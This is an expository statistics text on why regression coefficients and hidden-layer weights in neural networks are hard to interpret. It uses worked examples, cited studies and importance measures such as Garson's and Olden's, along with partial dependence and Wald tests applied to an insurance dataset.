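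However, a pattern does not measure an input's effect with the others fixed. For least-squares regression, it is proportional to the covariance of each input with the response, which can be computed one input at a time without fitting a model. In the simulation, these covariances did as well as the patterns. If two brain processes occur together, the pattern shows both. Its sign can also depend on arbitrary choices such as the labelling of the classes, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the magnitudes.

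Whether a suppressor counts as important depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the response. By that standard, several popular explanation methods fail on their two-input problem, and one of these is partial dependence, which averages the predictions at each value of an input. But x₂ is important to someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, because removing it would ruin the predictions. The same caution applies to linear probes, which are regressions on a network's hidden units. Researchers have extended the pattern method to some non-linear models.

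### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs also makes coefficients less precise. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is r, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1−r²) times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs and the same residual noise. The factor is 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7.1 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 the coefficients are not identifiable. If x₂ always equals 2x₁, for example, the data determine only β₁ + 2β₂. The model may still predict well, because errors in the two coefficients largely cancel.

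The meaning of a coefficient depends on which other inputs are held fixed. The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model of New York apartment prices that has a negative coefficient on the total number of rooms, even though larger apartments cost more. The model also includes floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, and with those fixed, an extra room may just mean smaller rooms.

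Adding an input to a model can even reverse the sign of another input's coefficient. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. It halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people get flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A regression of flu on vaccination alone gives vaccination a positive coefficient, and adding age makes that coefficient negative.

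### Association and cause

Age is a confounder in this example because it affects both the response and another input. A suppressor affects another input but has no association with the response. An analyst needs to know how the data arose to tell which of the two an input is, because the coefficients alone are not enough.

Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Lipton also gives an example from credit scoring, where people can raise their score by asking for a higher credit limit, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

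In both examples the coefficient compares different people who differ in one input. Changing that input for one person might not have the same effect. A randomised trial removes much of this problem, because chance alone decides who receives the treatment. But even in a perfect trial, a logistic coefficient can change when the analyst adds an input unrelated to the treatment.

### Why logistic coefficients shift

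*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates this with an invented trial in two groups of patients:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention: dead, alive | 9, 1 | 5, 5 | 14, 6 |
| Control: dead, alive | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 6, 14 |
| Difference in risk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Logarithm of the odds ratio | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.69 |

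The odds ratio is the odds of death under the intervention divided by the odds under control, and the treatment coefficient in a logistic regression is its logarithm. A regression on treatment alone gives a coefficient of 1.69, and adding the patient's group as an input raises it to 2.20. There is no confounding, because each group is split equally between the two arms. There is also no interaction on the log-odds scale, because the odds ratio is 9 in both groups.

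The shift occurs because the log-odds of an average probability is not the average of the log-odds. Under the intervention, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.7, whose log-odds are 0.85. Their separate log-odds, 2.20 and 0, average to 1.10. In the control arm, the corresponding values are −0.85 and −1.10, so pooling the groups brings the two arms closer together on the log-odds scale.

A measure is collapsible if its overall value equals the average of its values within groups whenever the grouping is independent of the treatment. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) takes this definition from Judea Pearl. Differences in means or risks are collapsible, unlike odds ratios. Leaving such a grouping out of a linear regression therefore does not change what the treatment coefficient estimates.

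*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the gap widens as the omitted input becomes a stronger predictor. Suppose treatment adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. If half the untreated patients have log-odds of −1 and half have 1, the overall coefficient is 0.80. If their log-odds are −3 and 3, it is 0.20.

This behaviour confused people about whether to adjust logistic regressions for other inputs. According to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), adjustment makes the estimate less precise but can make the test for an effect more powerful. In the small trial above, for example, including the group in the model raises the standard error from 0.69 to 0.87, but the coefficient rises slightly more in proportion, so its ratio to the standard error increases from 2.46 to 2.53.

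Students often learn to detect confounding by adding an input and checking whether the coefficient changes. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) warns that such a change can combine confounding, differences in effect between groups and non-collapsibility. For the same reason, logistic coefficients from two studies with different inputs are not directly comparable.

*Regression and Causality* (2020) advises against logistic regression when the aim is to estimate an average effect over a whole population. That is sensible if the analyst reports only the coefficient. But the coefficient of 2.20 is correct for a patient whose group is known, and the fitted model can also be used to estimate the population effect. The analyst predicts each patient's probability with and without the treatment, then averages the differences to get the risk difference of 0.4.

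### Reference categories

A regression represents an input with several categories as dummy variables, each equal to 1 for one category and 0 otherwise. Lipton describes how the company behind the FICO credit score divides quantities such as the average age of a person's accounts into ranges and gives each range a dummy variable. The analyst leaves out one category, called the reference, and each dummy variable's coefficient is the difference between its category and the reference.

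Suppose the log-odds of repaying a loan are 1.0 for people with new accounts, 1.5 for those with older ones and 2.2 for those with the oldest. With new accounts as the reference, the coefficients are 0.5 and 1.2. With the oldest accounts as the reference, they are −1.2 for new accounts and −0.7 for the middle group. The predictions and the differences between categories are the same in both cases. If the reference category contains only a few people, however, each coefficient has a large standard error, even when the other categories are large.

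A model with an intercept has to leave out one category because the dummies would otherwise sum to 1 for every case, matching the intercept's constant input. One could then add 10 to the intercept and subtract 10 from each category's coefficient without changing any prediction.

When a model has an interaction between two inputs, the choice of reference category for one affects the coefficient of the other. The regression for exclusive-or was x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so the coefficient of x₁ is 1. If we reverse the coding of the second input by setting z = 1 − x₂, the same function becomes 1 − x₁ − z + 2x₁z, and the coefficient of x₁ is −1. The first coefficient is the effect of x₁ when x₂ = 0, and the second is its effect when z = 0, which means x₂ = 1.

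### Whether a linear model is easier to understand

Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He argues that people who call a model transparent may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Linear models clearly do better on the last of these, because their training has a provably unique solution, but they don't necessarily do better on the other two.

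A person can work through the nine-parameter exclusive-or network by hand in a minute, but not a regression with 10,000 inputs. Coefficients also mean little when their inputs are hard to understand. Suppose an analyst predicts deaths in hospital from the logarithm of the ratio of two blood measurements, averaged over six hours and divided by the ward's typical value. A coefficient of 0.3 on this input has its usual definition, but few doctors could use it. Lipton adds that linear models often need such engineered inputs to match the accuracy of networks, which usually work on raw or lightly processed data.

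Every coefficient in the 10,000-input regression may have all five properties. These properties let people interpret a coefficient on its own, but they don't guarantee that anyone can understand the model as a whole.

Rudin (2018) disagrees in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, though her argument does not depend on linearity. She argues that people should design models to be interpretable from the start, because trying to explain black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It adds that this rule would probably make black boxes rare in such decisions.

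A regression with thousands of obscure inputs would hardly satisfy Rudin either, so Lipton's examples barely weaken her position. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency, since a less accurate model might win doctors' trust and still be worse for patients. Rudin expects whoever deploys a black box to show that a transparent model would be less accurate. Who is right about a particular task depends largely on the measurable accuracy of the best simple model.

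### Whether people use visible coefficients well

Both sides assume that people benefit from a model they can understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs. The two-input version had coefficients of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Only the presentation differed, because the predictions were the same either way.

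In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged twelve apartments. Before seeing each prediction, they guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients guessed most accurately, as expected. But on ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-input black box (p = 0.5). On average, people's estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

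The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Leaving out an interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms keeps the coefficient simple, but it also caused this error. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

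In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before being introduced to the model. This time, showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had previously distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them on a high price.

To test this, they dropped the guessing step in a fourth experiment with 800 people and showed half of them a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before (p < 0.001), but with the warning there was no significant difference. This supports distraction as an explanation and shows that anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation.

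The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model on one task, and statisticians or doctors might do better. The eight-input model with visible coefficients gave the worst results in the first two experiments, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The coefficients were also useful to the researchers, who knew from the $350,000 per bathroom which apartments the model would overprice.

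## Why a weight in a hidden layer is not a coefficient

A GLM coefficient is identifiable as long as no input is a weighted sum of the others, meaning that only one value of it gives the distribution the model describes. In a network with a hidden layer, many sets of weights give exactly the same prediction for every possible input, so a single hidden-layer weight is not identifiable from any amount of data. The same weight may be positive in one set and negative in another.

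McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fitted a network with two hidden units to the yearly medical expenses on 1,338 insurance accounts. The number of children on the plan has a weight of 0.12 into one unit and −0.22 into the other. A linear regression on the same data has a single coefficient for children, $476 per child. The network's average prediction also rises steadily with the number of children, but neither weight gives the size of that increase, and the two weights have opposite signs.

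### Different weights, same function

The simplest way to change the weights without changing the function is to reorder the hidden units. The exclusive-or network from earlier computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If we list the second unit first, the first unit has a bias of −1 instead of 0 and an output weight of −2 instead of 1. A layer of q units has q! possible orders.

This causes trouble when comparing weights across fits, for example to get a bootstrap standard error. Averaging the two versions of the exclusive-or network, number by number, gives two identical units with a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.5. The outputs for the four cases are then 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, although both original networks give 0, 1, 1 and 0. In their simulations, McInerney and Burke had to rearrange the units of each fitted network to match the true one before comparing weights, but with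 real data there is no true network to match.

All the weights of a tanh unit can also change sign together without changing the network's output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 2tanh(x₁ − 3x₂) equals −2tanh(−x₁ + 3x₂). Sigmoid units allow the same flip if the output's intercept changes too, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Each of the q units can flip independently, which gives 2^q combinations of signs. Together with the q! orderings of the units, this makes 2^q · q! equivalent sets of weights, which is 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

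ReLU units allow rescaling by any positive number, but not this flip. For example, 3ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂). The weight of x₁ into this unit could be 1, 3, 0.001 or any other positive number, provided the output weight is adjusted to compensate, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function.

Training with a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, favours one scale. The way to write 3ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with the smallest penalty is approximately 2.06ReLU(1.46x₁ − 1.46x₂), where the squared weights into the unit add up to the square of the weight out of it. This scale comes from the penalty rather than the data, since any other scale would fit the data equally well.

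Softmax regression has a milder ambiguity than a hidden layer. Adding the same list of numbers to every category's coefficients doesn't change any of the probabilities, but setting one category's coefficients to zero makes the rest unique.

A similar convention, such as requiring positive output weights in decreasing order, could make the weights of a tanh layer unique, but it would not make them coefficients. A weight into a hidden unit multiplies an input in that unit's sum, and its effect on the prediction depends on the activation and on every other unit. In the exclusive-or network, x₁ has a weight of 1 into both hidden units, whatever their order, but whether increasing x₁ raises or lowers the prediction depends on x₂.

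### What the function still determines

The function itself remains identifiable, and so does anything calculated from it, such as the change in the prediction when an input rises by one unit. The weights can also be identifiable, except for reordering and sign flips. McInerney and Burke report that Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh or sigmoid units, if none of the units is redundant.

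A proof in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows why. It starts with two such tanh networks that compute the same function. In one network, it flips the signs of a unit's weights and bias wherever this makes the incoming weights and bias equal to those of a unit in the other. It then subtracts one network from the other. Each matching pair becomes a single term, multiplied by the difference between its two output weights, and the unmatched units remain as separate terms. These terms must sum to zero for every input. But tanh functions of different weighted sums can cancel everywhere only if all their multipliers are zero. So there are no unmatched units, and the matched ones have equal output weights.

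Charles Fefferman later proved a similar result for tanh networks with many hidden layers. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), he extended the network's function to complex numbers and showed that its singularities encode the number of layers and all the weights and biases. His theorem, as stated in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, excludes zero weights and biases, biases of equal absolute value in the same layer, and certain simple ratios between weights. Randomly drawn weights meet these conditions. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) seeks to replace the conditions with minimal ones and claims to settle the question completely for tanh.

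ReLU networks are more awkward, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. Reversing a unit's sign leaves behind a linear piece, and the pieces from several units can cancel. For example,

ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)

for every x. At x = 2 both sides are 2, and at x = 0.5 both are 1. No reordering or rescaling turns the left side into the right. Such cancellation needs an exact coincidence between weights, however, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses this fact to show that most layouts of ReLU networks have parameters that are unique up to reordering and rescaling, at least among typical parameters. (If the model also has a direct linear term, that term can absorb the leftover piece and no coincidence is necessary.)

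These theorems assume that we know the function exactly. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that finitely many observations are enough for well-behaved tanh networks, but the observations must still be exact. The same researchers had previously found that rounding the outputs can make even the function hard to recover. With m observations, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any method is at least of order 1/√m, and this bound can hold for m up to a number that grows exponentially with depth. Even if a weight is identifiable in principle, we may therefore be unable to estimate it accurately from noisy data.

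If all the first-layer weights leaving an input are zero, they are also zero in every reordered, flipped or rescaled version of the network. McInerney and Burke can therefore test whether those weights are all zero as a group, although a test of a single weight depends on which unit it belongs to.

### Redundant units

The uniqueness results fail if a smaller network could compute the same function. McInerney and Burke list three ways this can happen with sigmoid units. An output weight may be zero, so the unit's incoming weights can take any values. Two units may have the same weighted sum, apart from its sign. Then only their combined output weight matters, so 2tanh(x) + 3tanh(x) and 100tanh(x) − 95tanh(x) are the same function. Or a unit's weighted sum may be constant, so its output only shifts the intercept.

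In all these cases the weights can vary continuously without changing any prediction, so the likelihood is flat in some direction and the usual formula for standard errors fails. Near-redundancy can also cause problems. McInerney and Burke simulated data from networks with six hidden units and six inputs, three of them irrelevant. When they fitted the same kind of network without a penalty, they obtained a valid covariance matrix for the parameters in only 30% to 46% of datasets. Increasing the sample from 100 to 5,000 cases did not help. A small penalty raised the figure to at least 96%, but their tests still found effects of irrelevant inputs far too often.

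### One number per input, rebuilt from the weights

Since single weights are so hard to interpret, researchers have tried to combine them into one number per input. The two best-known methods both use the weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. If wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to unit j and vⱼ is that unit's output weight, the usual version of Garson's measure, which *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses, is

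Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| (|wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ|wⱼₖ|) / Σⱼ |vⱼ|

It divides each unit's importance, |vⱼ|, among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights. The results are shares that add up to 1. Olden's measure, also called the connection weight approach, keeps the signs and adds up the products:

Oᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢvⱼ

A chemical sensor gives a realistic example. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols in binary mixtures* reports these weights for a network that estimates the concentration of 2-nitrophenol from two electrical currents, one for that compound and one for the related 4-nitrophenol:

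| Hidden unit | Weight of 2-nitrophenol current | Weight of 4-nitrophenol current | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.511 | 2.358 | −0.271 |
| 2 | 2.728 | −0.632 | 0.329 |
| 3 | −2.119 | 1.830 | −0.370 |

The weights on the 2-nitrophenol current have mixed signs, but multiplying each by the corresponding output weight gives 0.41, 0.90 and 0.78, all positive. Over these units, Olden's measure, which sums the products, is 2.09 for this current and −1.52 for the other. Garson's shares are 59% and 41%. Both measures rank the compound's own current first. Olden's also suggests that the estimate falls when the other current rises, which Garson's cannot show.

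Another advantage of Olden's measure is that it stays the same under reordering, sign flips and rescaling, whereas Garson's changes under rescaling. In the network ReLU(9x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 9x₂), Garson's measure gives each input a share of 50%. Writing the first term as 0.1ReLU(90x₁ + 10x₂) leaves the function unchanged but cuts the share of x₁ to 17%.

Several formulas also go by Garson's name. The one in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) includes the output weight in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and a unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* describes the omission of output weights as a drawback of Garson's original method and treats the version that includes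 them as a modification. Readers who find a "Garson importance" in an applied paper need to check which formula produced it.

Olden's measure would be a true coefficient if the hidden units had linear activations. The network would then collapse into one linear predictor, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* takes input contributions directly from its coefficients in that case. With other activations, the measure can be badly wrong, as two tiny ReLU networks show:

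|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so O = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so O = 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

The input of the first network receives a score of 0, although it completely determines the output. The second network computes a straight line with a slope of 1, yet its input receives a score of 2. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the method ignores all biases and activation functions, and this is enough to make it fail on these two networks.

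For a single layer of ReLU units, Olden's sum of products equals the output's slope at very large values of the input plus its slope at very negative ones, because each unit that uses the input is active at one end of the input's range and inactive at the other. For |x| these slopes are 1 and −1, and for x they are both 1. In the exclusive-or network each input scores −1, entirely because of the slope at values above 1, where there are no data.

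With tanh units, the measure depends on how steep the function can become, not on how much its output changes. Both 10tanh(0.1x) and 0.1tanh(10x) score 1, but between x = −10 and x = 10 the first rises by 15.2 and the second by 0.2.

A large bias can also make importance measures misleading. The example in *Variable importance using connection weights*, a manual page for the R package NeuralNetTools, has two inputs and two hidden units. If its numbers follow the order of R's nnet package, with each bias first, one unit has a bias of 13.12 and weights of 1.49 and 0.16. For inputs of ordinary size, the large bias keeps this unit's sigmoid output almost exactly at 1. Olden's measure still includes the unit's weights, and gives −0.93 for the first input and −0.21 for the second, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. The slopes of the network at zero depend almost entirely on the other unit, whose weights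 are −0.19 and −0.16, so the slopes have a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Garson's shares, 68% and 32%, also overstate the difference between the inputs.

The manual warns users to compare these scores only between inputs of the same model. A regression coefficient has units, such as dollars per child, so analysts can compare it between models with the same other inputs.

### Evidence from simulations

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks*, tested their measure, the sums of products, on simulated data because nobody knows the true importance of the inputs in a real dataset. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The average similarity between its rankings and the true ones was 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method, which ecologists used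 most, performed worst.

Andreas Fischer later criticised the design of most such comparisons and ran his own simulation. He found Garson's method preferable to Olden's in every sample.

Both findings can be correct. Olden's products cancel when an input raises the prediction in one range and lowers it in another, as with |x|, while Garson's absolute values cannot cancel. But two units may also have opposite effects that do cancel in the output. For example, x₂ has no effect in tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ + x₂). Olden's measure correctly gives it 0, but Garson's gives it a third of the importance. A simulation can therefore favour either method, depending on the functions in it. Neither finding justifies using either score on a network whose function is unknown.

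Garson's and Olden's measures were both designed for one hidden layer. NeuralNetTools extends Olden's to several layers by multiplying the weights along the longer paths. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) considers weight-based measures unlikely to work well in deep networks, because a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive. Applied researchers still publish Garson's shares, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, which gives another formula for them.

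### Different functions, equal accuracy

Even a perfect summary of one network might not describe another trained on the same data. Reordering, flipping and rescaling do not change the function, but training can also produce different functions that fit equally well. Suppose the response equals x and every case in the data has x ≥ 0. The functions x, ReLU(x) and |x| all fit the data perfectly, and would fit a test set from the same source perfectly too. At x = −2, they predict −2, 0 and 2. Written with ReLU units as above, they have Olden scores of 2, 1 and 0.

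Leo Breiman drew statisticians' attention to this multiplicity of good models in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). D'Amour and colleagues later studied it in modern machine learning as underspecification. It also affects ordinary regression when inputs are strongly correlated. It can be greater in a network because the shape of the function can vary as well.

McInerney and Burke fitted networks with two to five hidden units to insurance data, and the error on held-out data did not improve with more than two. Body mass index, smoking and the number of children were statistically significant in all four networks. Age was significant in all but the four-unit network. An analyst who chose four units would have predicted about as well but might have concluded that age did not matter, although older people in these data clearly have higher expenses.

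This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the four-unit network could contain the same age curve as the others but estimate it less precisely. Comparing the networks' predictions for the same people at different ages would show whether the curves match, but comparing their weights would not, because the networks have different numbers of units.

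## Effects, tests and intervals for small networks

Since the weights in a hidden layer cannot serve as coefficients, analysts use changes in the network's predictions instead, such as the difference between its predictions for the same person at 40 and at 50. Under some conditions, they can also compute standard errors for these changes.

### Three averages that reduce to a coefficient

Let f(x) be the prediction for a case with inputs x. The average marginal effect of xⱼ is the slope of f in the direction of xⱼ, averaged over the n cases in the data:

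AMEⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ

Partial dependence is a curve rather than a number. To compute it at a value v, the analyst sets xⱼ to v for every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with xⱼ = v)

McInerney and Burke bring this curve closer to a coefficient by taking its change over a step d, which they suggest setting to 1 or to the input's standard deviation. Their covariate effect is

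Eⱼ(v, d) = PDⱼ(v + d) − PDⱼ(v)

In a linear model, all three measures of effect give the coefficient. The slope in the direction of xⱼ is βⱼ for every case, so the average slope is also βⱼ. Setting xⱼ to v for every case gives an average prediction of βⱼv plus a constant, a straight line in v with slope βⱼ. A step of d along this line adds βⱼd, or βⱼ when d is 1.

In logistic regression, this is true of the log-odds but not of the probability, whose slope is βp(1−p). For the two patients in the earlier example, with β = 0.7 and probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05, the slopes are 0.175 and 0.033, so the average marginal effect is 0.104.

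When the effect differs between cases, average effects also depend on who is in the data. Suppose predicted expenses rise by 2 per decade of age for non-smokers and by 5 for smokers. If one person in five smokes, the average marginal effect of age is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. If half smoke, it is 3.5, although the function is the same.

Positive and negative slopes can also cancel in the average marginal effect, which is zero for the function |x| with cases at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The covariate effect is more informative here because it depends on the starting point. With d = 1, it is −1 at x = −2 and 1 at x = 1.

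McInerney and Burke use the delta method to put a confidence band around the covariate effect. If g is the vector of the effect's rates of change with respect to each parameter, and V is the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates, the variance of the effect is approximately gᵀVg. In a linear model, the effect of increasing a covariate by d is dβⱼ, so its standard error is d times that of βⱼ. For example, their linear regression of medical expenses gives $476 per child with a standard error of $138, so two more children add $952 with a standard error of $276.

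### Testing all the weights of one input

An input has no influence on the prediction if all the weights leaving it are zero. McInerney and Burke test this hypothesis with a Wald test, which compares estimates with their standard errors. For one weight, the test statistic is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. If the true weight is zero and the sample is large, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For several weights with uncorrelated estimates, the test statistic is the sum of the squared ratios, with one degree of freedom per weight.

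Suppose an input has weights of 0.36 and −0.18 into two hidden units, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.10. Each weight is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so testing it alone gives p = 0.07. Testing both together gives a chi-squared statistic of 1.8² + 1.8² = 6.48 on two degrees of freedom, and p = 0.04.

Estimated weights are usually correlated, and the general formula allows for this:

W = ŵᵀV_w⁻¹ŵ

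Here ŵ is the list of estimated weights leaving the input, and V_w is the part of V for those weights. Reordering the units rearranges ŵ and V_w in the same way, so W does not change. In the example, listing the second unit first and reversing its sign would give weights of 0.18 and 0.36, and W would still be 6.48. But a test of the first unit's weight would now concern a different unit.

The covariance matrix has to take account of the ridge penalty, which subtracts λ times the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. With a single weight, the calculation is short. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, −J(w − ŵ₀)²/2, where ŵ₀ is the estimate without a penalty and J is the curvature. Subtracting λw² and setting the derivative to zero gives

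ŵ = [J/(J + 2λ)]ŵ₀

The variance of ŵ₀ is 1/J, so the variance of ŵ is J/(J + 2λ)². The factor J/(J + 2λ) is the effective number of parameters. With λ = 0.01, a weight with J = 100 counts as 0.9998 of a parameter, while a weight with J = 0.02 counts as half.

For the whole network, J becomes a matrix, and the same steps give

V = (J + 2λI)⁻¹J(J + 2λI)⁻¹ and A = (J + 2λI)⁻¹J

where I is the identity matrix. McInerney and Burke add up the diagonal entries of A for the weights leaving the input and use the sum as the degrees of freedom for W. With a small penalty, it is close to the number of hidden units.

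The penalty makes the standard error finite even when the data contain almost no information about a weight, but this can give a false sense of precision. If J is 0.0001, the standard error is 100 without the penalty and 0.5 with λ = 0.01, mostly because the penalty pulls the weight strongly towards zero.

### The insurance data

McInerney and Burke apply both tools to the 1,338 insurance accounts from the previous section. Splittgerber and colleagues call these data synthetic and report that the source textbook describes them as created from US Census Bureau statistics. RDocumentation's *insurance*, the manual page for a copy of the dataset, also describes them as simulated. The results can therefore illustrate the methods, but they are not evidence about real patients.

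In five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, linear regression had a root-mean-square error of $6,107. A network with two hidden units had an error of $4,634, which is 24% lower. The table compares the two models. The network's weights apply to standardised expenses, ages, body mass indices (BMI) and numbers of children, so their sizes are not comparable with those of the linear coefficients.

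| Input | Linear coefficient ($1,000s) | p-value, linear | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | p-value, both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.257 | < 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.06 | < 0.001 |
| Male | −0.131 | 0.693 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.101 |
| BMI | 0.339 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.49 | < 0.001 |
| Children | 0.476 | < 0.001 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.001 |
| Smoker | 23.849 | < 0.001 | 1.78 | 14.54 | < 0.001 |
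| Northwest | −0.353 | 0.459 | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.415 |
| Southeast | −1.035 | 0.031 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Southwest | −0.960 | 0.045 | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.016 |

At the 5% level, the two models give different results only for the southeast region. The weight of −0.11 from sex into the first unit is significant on its own, but the joint test of both sex weights, which an analyst would normally want, shows no clear effect of sex.

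Changing everyone from non-smoker to smoker raises the network's prediction by $23,850 on average, almost exactly the linear coefficient. The network's covariate effect for children is also close to the linear coefficient, so its greater accuracy must come from patterns other than these average effects. An additive model, which has no interactions, also predicted less accurately than the network, so interactions probably account for part of the improvement.

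The covariate effects support this. Predicted expenses rise with BMI only between about 20 and 35, whereas the linear model adds $339 per point at every BMI. Smoking has a much larger effect at high BMI than at low. BMI and smoking are the only inputs with significant weights in the second hidden unit, which fits this interaction, but the weights alone would not show its size.

Age affects predicted expenses differently for smokers and non-smokers. With everyone set to non-smoker, an increase in age raises predicted expenses most at around 45, and less at younger and older ages. With everyone set to smoker, the increase is largest for young people and shrinks with age. The curve for the whole dataset resembles the one for non-smokers because most people in the data do not smoke. The linear model adds $257 per year of age for everyone.

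McInerney and Burke chose two hidden units by cross-validation on the same data they used for the tests. The p-values do not account for this choice, so they are probably somewhat too small.

### What an average effect hides

The exclusive-or network is the extreme case of an interaction. If its four cases are equally common, setting x₁ to 0 gives predictions of 0 at x₂ = 0 and 1 at x₂ = 1, and setting x₁ to 1 gives 1 and 0. The average is 0.5 both times, so the partial dependence is flat and the covariate effect is zero. The opposite effects, 1 at x₂ = 0 and −1 at x₂ = 1, appear only if x₂ is set to the same value for everyone.

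McInerney and Burke also look for interactions by computing the covariate effect twice, with a second input set to 0 and then 1 if it is binary, or to one standard deviation below and then above its mean if it is continuous. If xⱼ has no interactions, then f(x) = g(xⱼ) + h(the other inputs). Subtracting one partial dependence from the other cancels the average of h and leaves Eⱼ(v, d) = g(v + d) − g(v). This does not depend on the other inputs, so two different curves imply an interaction.

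This check can miss interactions among three inputs. Suppose the response is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no inputs equal 1, and all eight combinations are equally common. Fixing any one input leaves the exclusive-or of the other two, or its negation, and the average effect of each remaining input is again zero.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because partial dependence combines values that may never occur together. Computing it for the number of bedrooms, for example, requires setting that number to one for every apartment, however large. The network still makes a prediction for a very large one-bedroom apartment, but no data constrain that prediction.

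A small example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the data contain three cases, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), with responses 0, 1 and 2. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² all fit perfectly:

| Function | PD at x₁ = 0 | PD at x₁ = 1 | PD at x₁ = 2 | Average marginal effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² | 16.7 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 1 |

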